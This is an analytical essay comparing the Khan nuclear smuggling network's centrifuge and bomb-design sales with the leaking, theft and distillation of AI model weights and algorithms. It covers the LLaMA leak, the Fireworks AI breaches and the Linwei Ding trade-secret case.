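R. Scott Kemp is a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who once advised the US State Department. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge of the kind developed in the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. He adds that a secret plant would be extremely hard to detect.

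He based this on the history of centrifuges in 20 countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview about the article, he mentions 21 programmes, probably because one country had more than one. He interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with very modest resources, which many or most developing countries could now match. Centrifuge design has hardly changed since the 1960s, while ordinary factories have improved greatly. He estimates that technology had stopped being a real barrier by the end of the 1980s.

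More than half a century ago, a report by the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, since declassified and published by the National Security Archive (2012), concluded that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. American officials at the time agreed that a determined country could build one, though it would have to solve complex technical problems.

Kemp's finding counts against export controls, which work by denying a state something it cannot make for itself. If a state can make an adequate centrifuge from uncontrolled materials, export controls cannot stop it, and it has no need to place a suspicious order that might alert anyone. The finding also makes Khan less important, because he could only have been decisive if his customers had no other way to get centrifuges. If Iran could have developed a simple machine at home, the 1987 sale did not give it an ability it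 would otherwise have lacked, and arresting Khan in 1986 would not have kept it from enriching uranium for long.

Libya is difficult to reconcile with this argument, because it spent about ten years trying to build its own centrifuge, with help from a European expert, and never got one to work. Kemp told MIT News that states must still know how to run a research programme, and that the political and bureaucratic institutions of Libya, and possibly Iraq, had held them back. He calls such states a small subset of future proliferators. They may be a much larger share of the states that buy from smugglers, since a country with a well-run laboratory has less reason to buy.

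Kemp's argument also leaves some use for export controls, because he accepts that obstacles to technology can make a badly run programme's problems worse. Controls would then matter most for the weakest buyers and least for competent states. Kemp would put more effort into reducing states' desire for the bomb, by easing threats to their security and making the weapons less prestigious. He notes that most countries able to make centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built nuclear weapons.

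The history of such countries shows that they could develop a working centrifuge, but it is weaker evidence that a poor state under sanctions could secretly build and run thousands of them. In LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, the former British diplomat Peter Jenkins praises the article but doubts it will settle a question that has divided American specialists since 1945.

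### Three customers with related designs

Khan's three customers are a natural comparison because they all received versions of the same two centrifuges. The entries below for Iran and Libya come mostly from IAEA inspections. Those for North Korea are much less certain because they depend on accounts from Khan, Musharraf and Heinonen, and on what Hecker saw in 2010.

| | Iran | Libya | North Korea |
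|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | P-1 drawings and plant layouts in 1987; P-2 drawings in 1996 | Some P-1 drawings in 1991; later full P-1 and P-2 sets, date unclear | P-1 and P-2 drawings, by Khan's account |
| Machines and parts | Parts of two P-1s in 1987; about 500 sets of P-1 parts in 1994–1996 | 20 complete P-1s in 1997; two sample P-2s in 2000; many P-2 parts | About two dozen P-1s and P-2s, between 1997 and 2002 |
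| Training | Questions to middlemen at meetings | Courses in supporting skills, none in assembling or running a centrifuge | Ten experts living at Kahuta, by Khan's account |
| Skill at home | Three researchers until 1993, then a small team; later many workshops | A failed centrifuge project and little industry | Long experience with reactors and uranium; own enrichment research |
| Years to a working machine | About 12 from the first drawings | Three or five from the first complete machines; about nine or 11 from the first drawings | Unknown |
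| Years to a plant | 20, including a political suspension | Never finished one | Between eight and 13 from delivery to the plant Hecker saw |

Drawings alone did not bring quick results. Iran had a detailed set from 1987 but needed about 12 years to get a centrifuge working. Libya had less experience but received complete machines, and had one spinning within three or five years of delivery. North Korea had its own nuclear industry, and apparently also had samples to take apart and engineers to learn from. It is the only customer known to have built a large plant within about a decade of the main delivery.

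Persistence seems to have mattered as much as anything Khan supplied. Iran kept working through a decade of failures and eventually got its plant, while Libya ordered a much larger one and gave up.

Khan's career supports the idea that experienced people matter more than written designs. He had spent years around Urenco's work, and he enriched uranium in Pakistan in little more than two years. Iran had drawings of a machine that Pakistan had already built, but it took about five times as long to get a centrifuge working. Khan also had a government that gave him almost anything he asked for and European suppliers who faced few export controls, so his experience in the industry can't explain the whole difference.

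Three cases are too few to prove which kind of help mattered most, because the customers differed in almost every row of the table. North Korea had both the best teachers and the strongest nuclear industry, so either could explain its success. Iran had the least help from experienced people, but it also had only three researchers for the first six years.

The buyers' motives also differed. Montgomery suggests that Libya may have wanted its programme partly as a bargaining chip. If so, its slow progress is weak evidence about the value of what it bought. Iran paused enrichment because it was negotiating. North Korea had fewer foreign ties to lose and did not let anyone interrupt its programme in the same way.

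Secrecy makes the comparison even less reliable. The dates record when a state admitted something or when outsiders saw it, which may be years after it happened. Hecker thought North Korea had run centrifuges elsewhere before it showed him the plant. Iran told inspectors that it had left the P-2 drawings untouched for six years, but it had reasons to say so, and nobody can be sure it was true. If Hecker was right and Iran used the drawings earlier than it said, the designs were useful sooner than the table suggests.

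### Whether the designs saved time

Montgomery argues that Khan's designs slowed down the programs that used them rather than saving them years. Urenco had already abandoned the machine whose plans Khan stole, and the plans were incomplete and partly wrong. Pakistan dropped work on a simpler centrifuge to pursue this one and had to change the rest of its enrichment plans to match. Iran and Libya then inherited a complicated machine without knowing why its designers had made their choices. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its eventual centrifuge, while countries that developed simpler ones themselves took an average of two.

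The comparison is not quite fair. Pakistan enriched its first uranium little more than two years after Khan's return, so the six years must be the time it took to reach a later, more finished design. Many of the countries in the average probably had more industry than Pakistan did in the 1970s and might have developed any machine faster. So some of the four-year difference could be due to Pakistan's circumstances rather than the stolen plans.

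Libya, by contrast, almost certainly saved time by buying from Khan, even though it could do very little with what it gained. It had no working centrifuge after a decade of its own research, but had one or two successful tests within a few years of receiving Khan's machines. It is harder to tell whether Iran saved time. Kemp's history suggests that a well-staffed Iranian team might have built a simple centrifuge by 1990, but Iran's actual team that year had three people, who would probably have made slow progress with or without drawings.

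The designs seem to have helped buyers more later, once they had skilled people. North Korea apparently skipped the poorer machine and went straight to the P-2. Iran developed its IR-2 from the P-2 drawings it had once put aside. Montgomery writes that Iran could not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009, which he takes as a sign of how long the old design held Iran back. But Iran told the IAEA in November 2007 that it was already running mechanical tests on a new generation of centrifuges, so the delay may have been somewhat shorter.

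Montgomery also lists ways Khan's help exposed his buyers. Because the buyers used the same parts, intelligence agencies learned what to look for, and the discovery of the network revealed much of what the buyers were doing. Knowledge of the machines later helped saboteurs attack Iran's plant with the computer virus Stuxnet. He concludes that the spread of centrifuges turned out to be a success for nonproliferation.

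Montgomery's argument is convincing for Libya, whose purchases led to its disarmament, but much less so for Iran and North Korea. Most of the cascades at Iran's main plant in 2025 still used centrifuges descended from Khan's designs. Montgomery acknowledges that the P-2 has no doubt added to the size of North Korea's arsenal, though he rightly points out that Khan did not bring forward its first test, which used plutonium. The first ten years after each sale support his argument, but over 25 or 30 years the designs look considerably more useful.

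There is less evidence about the weapon design, because no customer is known to have built a bomb from it. The closest comparisons are the Soviet and Pakistani programmes. Both teams still had years of work to do after receiving a tested design, but they knew it would explode. That certainty would be most useful to a state with too little fissile material to risk any on a failed test. Libya, which had no highly enriched uranium for a bomb, saved nothing by having the papers.

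## AI weights and algorithms compared with weapon designs and know-how

Libya could not use its weapon design documents without highly enriched uranium, and Iran needed years to turn drawings into a working centrifuge. Stolen AI technology might be just as slow to use, or it might work on the first day, depending mainly on whether the thief has a trained model's weights or only the algorithm behind it.

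### Who compares AI with nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It sorts them into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international strategy, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety rules. No group is specifically about leaked designs, but several of the works on strategy propose controlling AI with methods borrowed from nuclear nonproliferation.

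In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose that governments treat advanced AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium, and guard weights and research ideas like weapon secrets. They warn that nobody can take weights back once they are published. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in *Lock Down the Labs*, from *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI secrets would soon deserve at least as much protection as nuclear ones, and pointed out that a finished model is just "a large file on a computer". The writer Sebastian Mallaby has called for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*.

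Hendrycks and Aschenbrenner both group weights and algorithms together as secrets worth stealing. Both are worth stealing, but a thief would need very different resources to use weights than to use algorithms.

### Matching the parts

| In a nuclear programme | Closest AI counterpart | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| A finished machine | Weights | Copies are nearly free and work exactly like the original |
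| A design | An algorithm | Some methods improve a model that the thief already has |
| Fissile material | Compute | Anyone can buy or rent some, and using it does not use it up |
| Engineers' tacit knowledge | Experience of training large models | AI can do some of the engineers' work |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), says that a thief with the weights of a leading model gets "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can run the model, or train it a little further for a new purpose, without doing the original research. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes a more careful judgement from an earlier RAND report, that in some but not all cases a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The exceptions presumably include thieves who cannot get enough chips to run it.

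The closest thing to model weights that the Khan network sold was the 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges that went to Libya. Libya needed years to get one running at speed. Running a model is much easier, because the software is widely available and a copied file has no parts to align or balance. A thief can also put copies of the model on as many computers as he can afford, whereas Libya could not simply copy its 20 centrifuges to get more.

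Weights also resemble enriched uranium in that both are the product of a long and expensive process. Someone who stole enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb would not need an enrichment plant, just as someone who steals weights does not need to train a model. But the uranium would make only one bomb, and its owner would notice it was missing.

An algorithm is more like a design. The RAND study divides what it calls algorithmic insights into methods for training a model, for improving it afterwards, and for running it well. Some are large engineering systems with tens of thousands of lines of code, while others are compact enough to reveal in a conversation. Experts at RAND's workshop thought this was true even of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture most modern language models are based on.

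A stolen method can be worth more than a stolen model, because the thief can use it again for every later model. The RAND study gives the example of a technique for training models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Anyone who had obtained it before publication could have used it to improve every language model they trained from then on. They would still have needed compute, data and skilled engineers, because the technique alone would not have given them a model to run. A thief without these resources could sell the method to someone who had them, much as Khan sold Urenco's designs.

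Methods applied after a model's main training resemble a weapon design less closely. Many are inexpensive, and a small team could use them to improve a model whose weights are already public. Libya had no such starting point, because highly enriched uranium is not publicly available.

Engineers can also learn from a model's weights some of the methods used to make them, as they can from a sample centrifuge. But while they can measure the centrifuge's parts, they can learn little from the weights about the failed experiments and the data that went into the model.

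### Chips, centrifuges and uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, compares chips to centrifuges and data centres to enrichment plants, because chips process data as centrifuges process uranium. This is more exact than the common comparison of compute to uranium. Enrichment capacity matters to nuclear inspectors because it determines breakout time, the minimum time a state would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Similarly, the number of chips someone has sets a minimum time for training a model of a given size.

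Sastry and colleagues find this encouraging because governments have some experience of controlling physical equipment. They also point out that chips are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material, because they are not radioactive, and that releasing weights has no obvious nuclear parallel. Even a state that controlled every chip factory could do little about a trained model that was already on the internet.

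In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an AI Frontiers article, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the comparison. They argue that nonproliferation works because suppliers can keep plutonium and enriched uranium from others, and that AI has no input that anyone can withhold as effectively. Advanced chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company makes most of them using machines from a single Dutch manufacturer, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of restricted chips to China. Horowitz and Kahn also expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually and better algorithms to reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

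They are right that chips are easier to obtain than bomb fuel, but they make enriched uranium sound scarcer than it is. They describe it as a specialised mineral of limited availability, but it is a manufactured product, and Kemp's research suggests that most states could build the centrifuges to make it. Advanced chip production is, if anything, more concentrated than the production of centrifuge parts was in Khan's day, when he could spread the work over several countries.

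The larger difference is in how people get access to the equipment. A company can rent thousands of chips by the hour for some ordinary purpose without owning any, whereas Khan's customers could not rent a centrifuge cascade. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that nuclear inspectors have a fairly sharp line between civil and military programmes, which AI lacks. The Khan affair shows that the nuclear line was less sharp than this implies, because the same centrifuges could enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for bombs. Inspectors could at least measure how far a country had enriched its uranium, but no similar measurement separates a harmless training run from a dangerous one.

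### How much experience counts

Training a very large model takes engineers who have done something like it before. They have to keep thousands of chips working together, notice when a run is going wrong, and decide which small experiments to repeat at a larger scale. Some of this knowledge is written down in a company's code and internal documents, and the rest is known only to its employees. The RAND study treats staff as one of the main ways in which methods leak, through spies, careless conversations and conference talks.

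The Chinese company DeepSeek shows that good methods can make up for a shortage of chips. Its 2024 and 2025 models competed with leading American ones on several tests, though it used about a tenth of the compute to train them. DeepSeek put the cost of one model's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. Outside analysts thought the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. A rival that stole only the recipe for the final run would have avoided many of the experiments but would still have needed the people and machines to carry it out.

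This resembles the early years at Kahuta, when Khan had the drawings but his engineers still lacked the skill. The evidence about AI is thinner, because MacKenzie and Spinardi could compare several countries' bomb programmes, while the RAND study relied on 20 experts and a literature search. AI engineers also learn faster from mistakes, since a failed test run may take only hours and doesn't break any machinery.

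Some writers doubt that secrecy can protect methods for long. Hatz describes the philosopher Toby Ord's 2022 study of Soviet spying on the first American bomb project. Ord concluded that the main ideas of AI would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, leaving rivals close behind. His evidence supports the claim about leaks better than the claim that rivals would be close behind, since the Soviet Union still took four years to copy the Nagasaki bomb.

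### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real model. A model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total for training is therefore roughly

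operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, a data centre with 100,000 chips would finish in about 35 days, while a small group with eight chips would need roughly 1,200 years.

| What the thief has | Training still to do | Time on eight chips |
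|---|---|---|
| The weights | None | None |
| The algorithm | 1.2 × 10^26 operations | About 1,200 years |
| An algorithm that needs 1,000 times less training | 1.2 × 10^23 operations | About 14 months |
| An algorithm that needs 10,000 times less training | 1.2 × 10^22 operations | About 43 days |

Someone who steals the weights skips the training computation and only has to run the model. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^12 for a model with a trillion parameters, so eight chips could in principle produce more than a thousand tokens a second. The chips would need enough memory to hold the model, and memory speed would probably slow them down, but running it would still take only one large server, not a data centre.

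At one byte per parameter, the weights would fill a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. That is a thousand times the 1,000 megabytes that Albright first reported for the Tinners' computer files, and about twice the 500 gigabytes in the later account. A company may notice a terabyte leaving its network, but an algorithm is much smaller and so harder to notice. The bomb designs in the Tinners' folders filled 58 pages, not counting duplicates, and one AI researcher guesses that a guide to the core of modern language models would take 30 pages.

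The example leaves out data, electricity, failed runs and salaries, which would all make the algorithm harder to use but add little to the cost of using stolen weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model (one whose weights the company keeps private) at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### If training became cheap

An algorithm as efficient as the one in the bottom row of the table would be comparable to Khan's drawings only if they had described a way to enrich uranium in a garage. It would be nearly as useful to a thief as the weights, and controls on large data centres would not prevent anyone from using it.

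The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a method of this kind. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models are the wrong type of algorithm for the most powerful AI and that somebody will eventually discover one that works more like the human brain. His main evidence is the brain. He thinks its outer layer, the cortex, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated many times, and that its design must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the human genome. Yet people with this design invented farming, science and rockets.

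Byrnes guesses, based on his view of what the brain computes, that AI with human-level ability and speed would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch. He also puts this at a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. His reference point is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, so his figure comes to 2 × 10^22, close to the lowest-compute case in the worked example. He thinks researchers would more likely use about ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. At the speeds assumed above, ten chips would take about eight weeks, but this makes no practical difference to his argument.

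Byrnes concludes that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system once the method was known. Governments would gain little from knowing the location of every large data centre. He also has little hope of stopping the research, because much of it consists of people testing small models and publishing the results. He recalls that the United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, failed to stop it spreading, and then lost in court.

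In the most detailed reply to the post, a commenter accepts that a new kind of AI might appear, but not that it would need so little computing power at first. Early versions would be inefficient, so they would first become useful on very large clusters of chips, perhaps in combination with language models. The commenter expects somebody to automate much of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A simple core idea can also take years to develop. The basics of language models would fit in that 30-page guide, but getting from them to today's systems took years of research.

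The same commenter questions how quickly an AI would move from human level to far beyond it. Byrnes likens his future system to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games and needed little extra work to become superhuman. The commenter estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play at Go took 30 to 300 times more compute. For someone with eight chips, a factor of 300 would turn 43 days into about 35 years.

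Other readers disputed the argument from the brain. One commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* points out that neuroscientists have studied the cortex for a long time without finding its core algorithm, so there is no strong reason to expect it within ten years. Another notes that several alternatives to the transformer have matched it without doing much better, which suggests a limit they all share. A third replies that the limit may belong to the whole current approach, in which case a different approach could avoid it. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, an older debate about a similar forecast by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one participant expected better software to bring a 10- to 1,000-fold gain before progress had to wait for new hardware. The top of that range corresponds to the 14-month row in the table.

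Byrnes has not shown that his estimate is right, and he says that he does not defend it in the post. But the main reply is less reassuring than it seems, because it is about who gets there first and how much warning everyone else has. Training could still become cheap enough for a small group later, and a year or so of warning would not be long to prepare for that.

Ordinary progress also reduces the compute needed, but more slowly. The RAND study reports that from 2012 to 2023 the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a 10,000-fold reduction takes almost nine years. One of Byrnes's commenters put the price of 3 × 10^23 operations at about $200,000 in 2025, which implies roughly $80 million for the full run in the example and $8,000 for the cheapest one. By the time an $80 million model costs $8,000 to reproduce,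 however, the leading developers will have moved far ahead of it. Byrnes's forecast is more alarming because the cheap system would also be the most capable one.

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that policy already relies too heavily on the assumption that dangerous models need large, visible clusters. It lists five developments that weaken this assumption, including small models, hidden models and training spread over many locations. None of the five requires a breakthrough like the one Byrnes expects.

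### How quickly models age

The weapon design that Libya received was still worth hiding 35 years after China tested it, and in 2025 Iran was still running centrifuges descended from the outdated P-1. A language model, by contrast, loses its lead within months, because competitors release better models and others catch up using cheaper methods. According to the RAND study, some algorithms give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

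Part of the contrast, according to Horowitz and Kahn, is that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the benefit of AI increases gradually with performance. A state that steals last year's model while its rival runs this year's therefore gains much less than a state that acquires its first bomb.

This works for competition between states but not for every kind of misuse. A model that can help a criminal break into old computer systems keeps that ability after better models appear, and becomes less dangerous only if the owners of those systems repair them. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, therefore wants governments to concentrate on what she calls adaptation buffers, the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it spreads to almost everyone, which defenders can use to prepare. She considers this approach more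 realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep the technology from spreading at all.

### Models that help their new owners

Khan's customers depended on middlemen or the staff at Kahuta to explain what they had bought. A capable model can explain documents, write and correct code, and suggest why an experiment failed. Someone who steals one could use its help to run it, adapt it or train its successor.

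That might reduce the advantage of having experienced engineers, whose shortage did much to slow Khan's customers. Horowitz and Kahn play down AI's contribution to weapons programmes by comparing it to having more physics PhDs, which governments do not regulate like weapons. But each physicist takes many years to educate, and Libya never had enough of them, whereas a copied model can work on as many problems at once as its owner's chips allow.

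Such help has limits. A model can pass on a company's unwritten practices only if it has learned them, and its advice does not produce chips or electricity. The advice probably helps most with software, where the model can test its own suggestions, and it would have been less useful for making Libya's missing rotors.

### Weights that anyone can download

Many developers publish their models' weights, some so that other people can build on them and others in the hope of winning customers from rivals. Someone who steals a closed model may therefore gain only its advantage over the best open one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that closed models are more capable on average, but the Centre for Future Generations describes open ones as rapidly closing the gap, which would reduce the gain from theft.

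Published model weights have no close equivalent in the nuclear record. Khan's laboratory published papers on centrifuges, but readers still had to build the machines, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can use published weights immediately. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) draws a broader contrast between fission, which requires rare materials and complicated plants, and AI models, which spread cheaply once their weights are public.

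Open publication also removes clues such as the orders, payments and journeys that investigators traced in the Khan case. Someone who downloads a public model is hard to distinguish from the thousands of students and companies that do the same.

### Whether to keep the analogy

Horowitz and Kahn would drop the nuclear comparison. They object that AI lacks a controllable input and is a general technology with mostly civilian uses, closer to electricity than to a warhead. They prefer to govern it through standards and existing bodies, such as those for medicines and aviation. They also fear that talk of an IAEA for AI leads people to expect more control over the spread of models than anyone can achieve.

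Hatz accepts most of these differences but still finds the analogy useful. History can show what would fail as well as what to copy, and a difference can be the most informative part for that purpose. Khan's customers, for example, made slow progress because they had a design but lacked material, machines and skill. If an AI thief has the equivalent of all three, the Khan case gives no reason to expect the same delay.

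Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, proposes different precedents: Unix source code, encryption software, and pirated music and films. In each case, the owners or governments tried and failed to restrict something that people could copy perfectly. These precedents are better guides than the Khan network to how weights might spread, but worse guides to what happens afterwards, because a copied song does not become more dangerous in the hands of a hostile state.

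The restraint most governments have shown over nuclear weapons may also be a poor guide to AI. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that only nine states have nuclear weapons mostly because other governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against the bomb. Few governments or companies are likely to decide against AI, which earns money and has many peaceful uses. They might still agree to avoid particular applications.

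Another difference is that private control is normal in AI but was a scandal in the nuclear case. Clary wrote of the Khan affair, in the thesis described by the Federation of American Scientists, that for the first time everything needed for a nuclear weapon, from the suppliers and the material to the warhead designs, was outside state oversight. Private companies have held the chips, weights and methods of modern AI from the beginning.

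*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, concludes that export controls and similar measures can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. It argues that in the long run, controlling models matters less than controlling what people need to do harm with them. Khan's weapon design was of no use as a weapon without highly enriched uranium. Similarly, someone who used a stolen model to plan a biological attack would still need a laboratory and materials, which governments can monitor. But a model that breaks into computers needs little beyond the chips it runs on and a network connection.

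## Leaks and thefts of AI models on record

The best-known leak of an AI model's weights is that of Meta's LLaMA, a family of four language models. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download copies. Meta asked websites to take copies down but kept supplying the weights to approved researchers.

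The leaked copies were useful almost immediately. Within about a week of the leak, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. That month, a Stanford team adapted the same model into a passable chatbot for less than $600 by training it on 52,000 examples generated by one of OpenAI's models.

Meta could not undo the leak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that hosting sites can deter many casual users by removing a model, but a determined person can still get a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere. In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta asking how it had weighed the risks. The next month, Meta published the weights of a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, which left the leaked models of little use to anyone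 who wanted the best available.

A second leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. People who tried it thought its answers resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model.

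### Whether anyone has stolen weights

Both of those leaks came from people who had received the weights legitimately. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft by an outsider. A possible exception, depending on what counts as confirmed, is NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-written stories and AI-made pictures. In October 2022 it announced that intruders had broken into its code repositories, and image models that many people took to be its own began to circulate online. The announcement mentioned software and source code but not weights.

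A clearer case followed in October 2026, when Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the first break-in affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Secrets are digital credentials that give access to an account or a program. A Chinese report, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), specifies that the intruders reached unfinished model weights.

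The thieves were probably after something other than the model. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed the first break-in on a well-known criminal group that wanted money. According to 杨, such groups steal access to AI services and resell it, leaving the victim to pay for the computing. A software company's unfinished model would be worth much less to them, and nobody has explained what they did with it.

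The December 2025 statement no longer holds in its broadest form, because a company has confirmed that intruders reached customers' unfinished models. It still seems to hold for the models that worry governments most, since no leading developer had publicly confirmed the theft of a finished model by early December 2026. That is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because a company can be honest about a theft and still be wrong about what was taken. When Fireworks published its first notice on 9 October, it had seen no sign that anyone had reached model data, and it took another month to report otherwise.

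Leading developers have also exposed source code and an unreleased model by accident. In 2026 Anthropic left nearly 2,000 files of source code open to the public for about three hours, according to Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*. OpenAI's coding tool briefly offered some customers GPT-5.5 before the model's release, and a few of them tried it. Source code can reveal methods, but neither mistake gave anyone a copy of a model.

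### The Google engineer

The fullest public account of an AI theft comes from the US prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan, where he was chief executive.

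The papers described the chips and software of Google's data centres, including the programs that make thousands of chips work together. They did not contain a model's weights or a recipe for training one. Sastry and colleagues compare data centres to enrichment plants, and in that comparison Ding had taken plans for the plant. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He would still have needed the chips, the money and a large team of engineers, and he is not known to have built one.

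His pitch to investors helped expose him. According to the 2024 indictment, Google noticed in early December 2023 that he was uploading files, and he told its investigator that he wanted them as a record of his own work. At the end of the month, the company learned that he had presented himself as the head of Zhisuan at an investors' conference in Beijing. It searched his past network activity only after that, and found uploads that had begun 19 months earlier. Google had missed nearly a year of copying, even though its computer security was probably better than that of almost any other company.

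The FBI arrested Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge upheld the theft counts but acquitted Ding of espionage. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and acquitted Ding because the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government.

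Ding is appealing against his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, an investment firm called MiraclePlus and three related funds. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds. China Money Network was still describing Ding as convicted of espionage that month, two months after the judge threw out those counts.

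Most of the evidence about the state's role concerns what Ding offered it. Late in 2023 he applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government and wrote that he wanted to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power. Khan had likewise offered his services to Pakistan in 1974 before anyone there recruited him, and governments that reward such volunteers can benefit from thefts they did not plan.

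### Staff who change employers

Companies were suing over engineers who moved to rivals well before today's language models. In 2017 Waymo, Google's self-driving car business, accused Uber of using about 14,000 files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded before he left Waymo. Waymo's evidence included a drawing of an Uber circuit board that closely resembled its own, which a supplier had emailed to Waymo by mistake. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in 2021 before he had served any of it.

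Elon Musk's xAI brought a similar case in August 2025 against a former engineer, Xuechen Li. It alleged that he had taken files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI, and said it had discovered this in a routine review of security logs. A month later it sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because it did not describe any misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to revise the complaint.

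These cases all involved files. An engineer who takes no documents still leaves with the experience of training large models. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law covers memorized secrets, but a former employer has to show that someone disclosed or used a particular one, and it has no claim to the engineer's ordinary skill. Prosecutors in the Khan affair had the same trouble with the people who trained Libya's technicians.

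Engineers legally move between AI companies every week and take their experience with them. They announce their new jobs publicly, but outsiders don't know what they tell their new colleagues.

### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer collects many answers from one model and trains another to produce similar ones. A developer that distils another company's model does not obtain its weights or learn how it was trained. It gets examples of good work to imitate, much as the North Koreans at Kahuta could learn by asking Khan's engineers questions. It must already have its own model and the compute and staff to train it. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, which is uncontroversial.

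OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The American government made a much broader accusation that September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. They wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that this was the core of the companies' strategy. They said,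 for example, that Moonshot had used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs misleading because it left out the true cost of data acquired this way.

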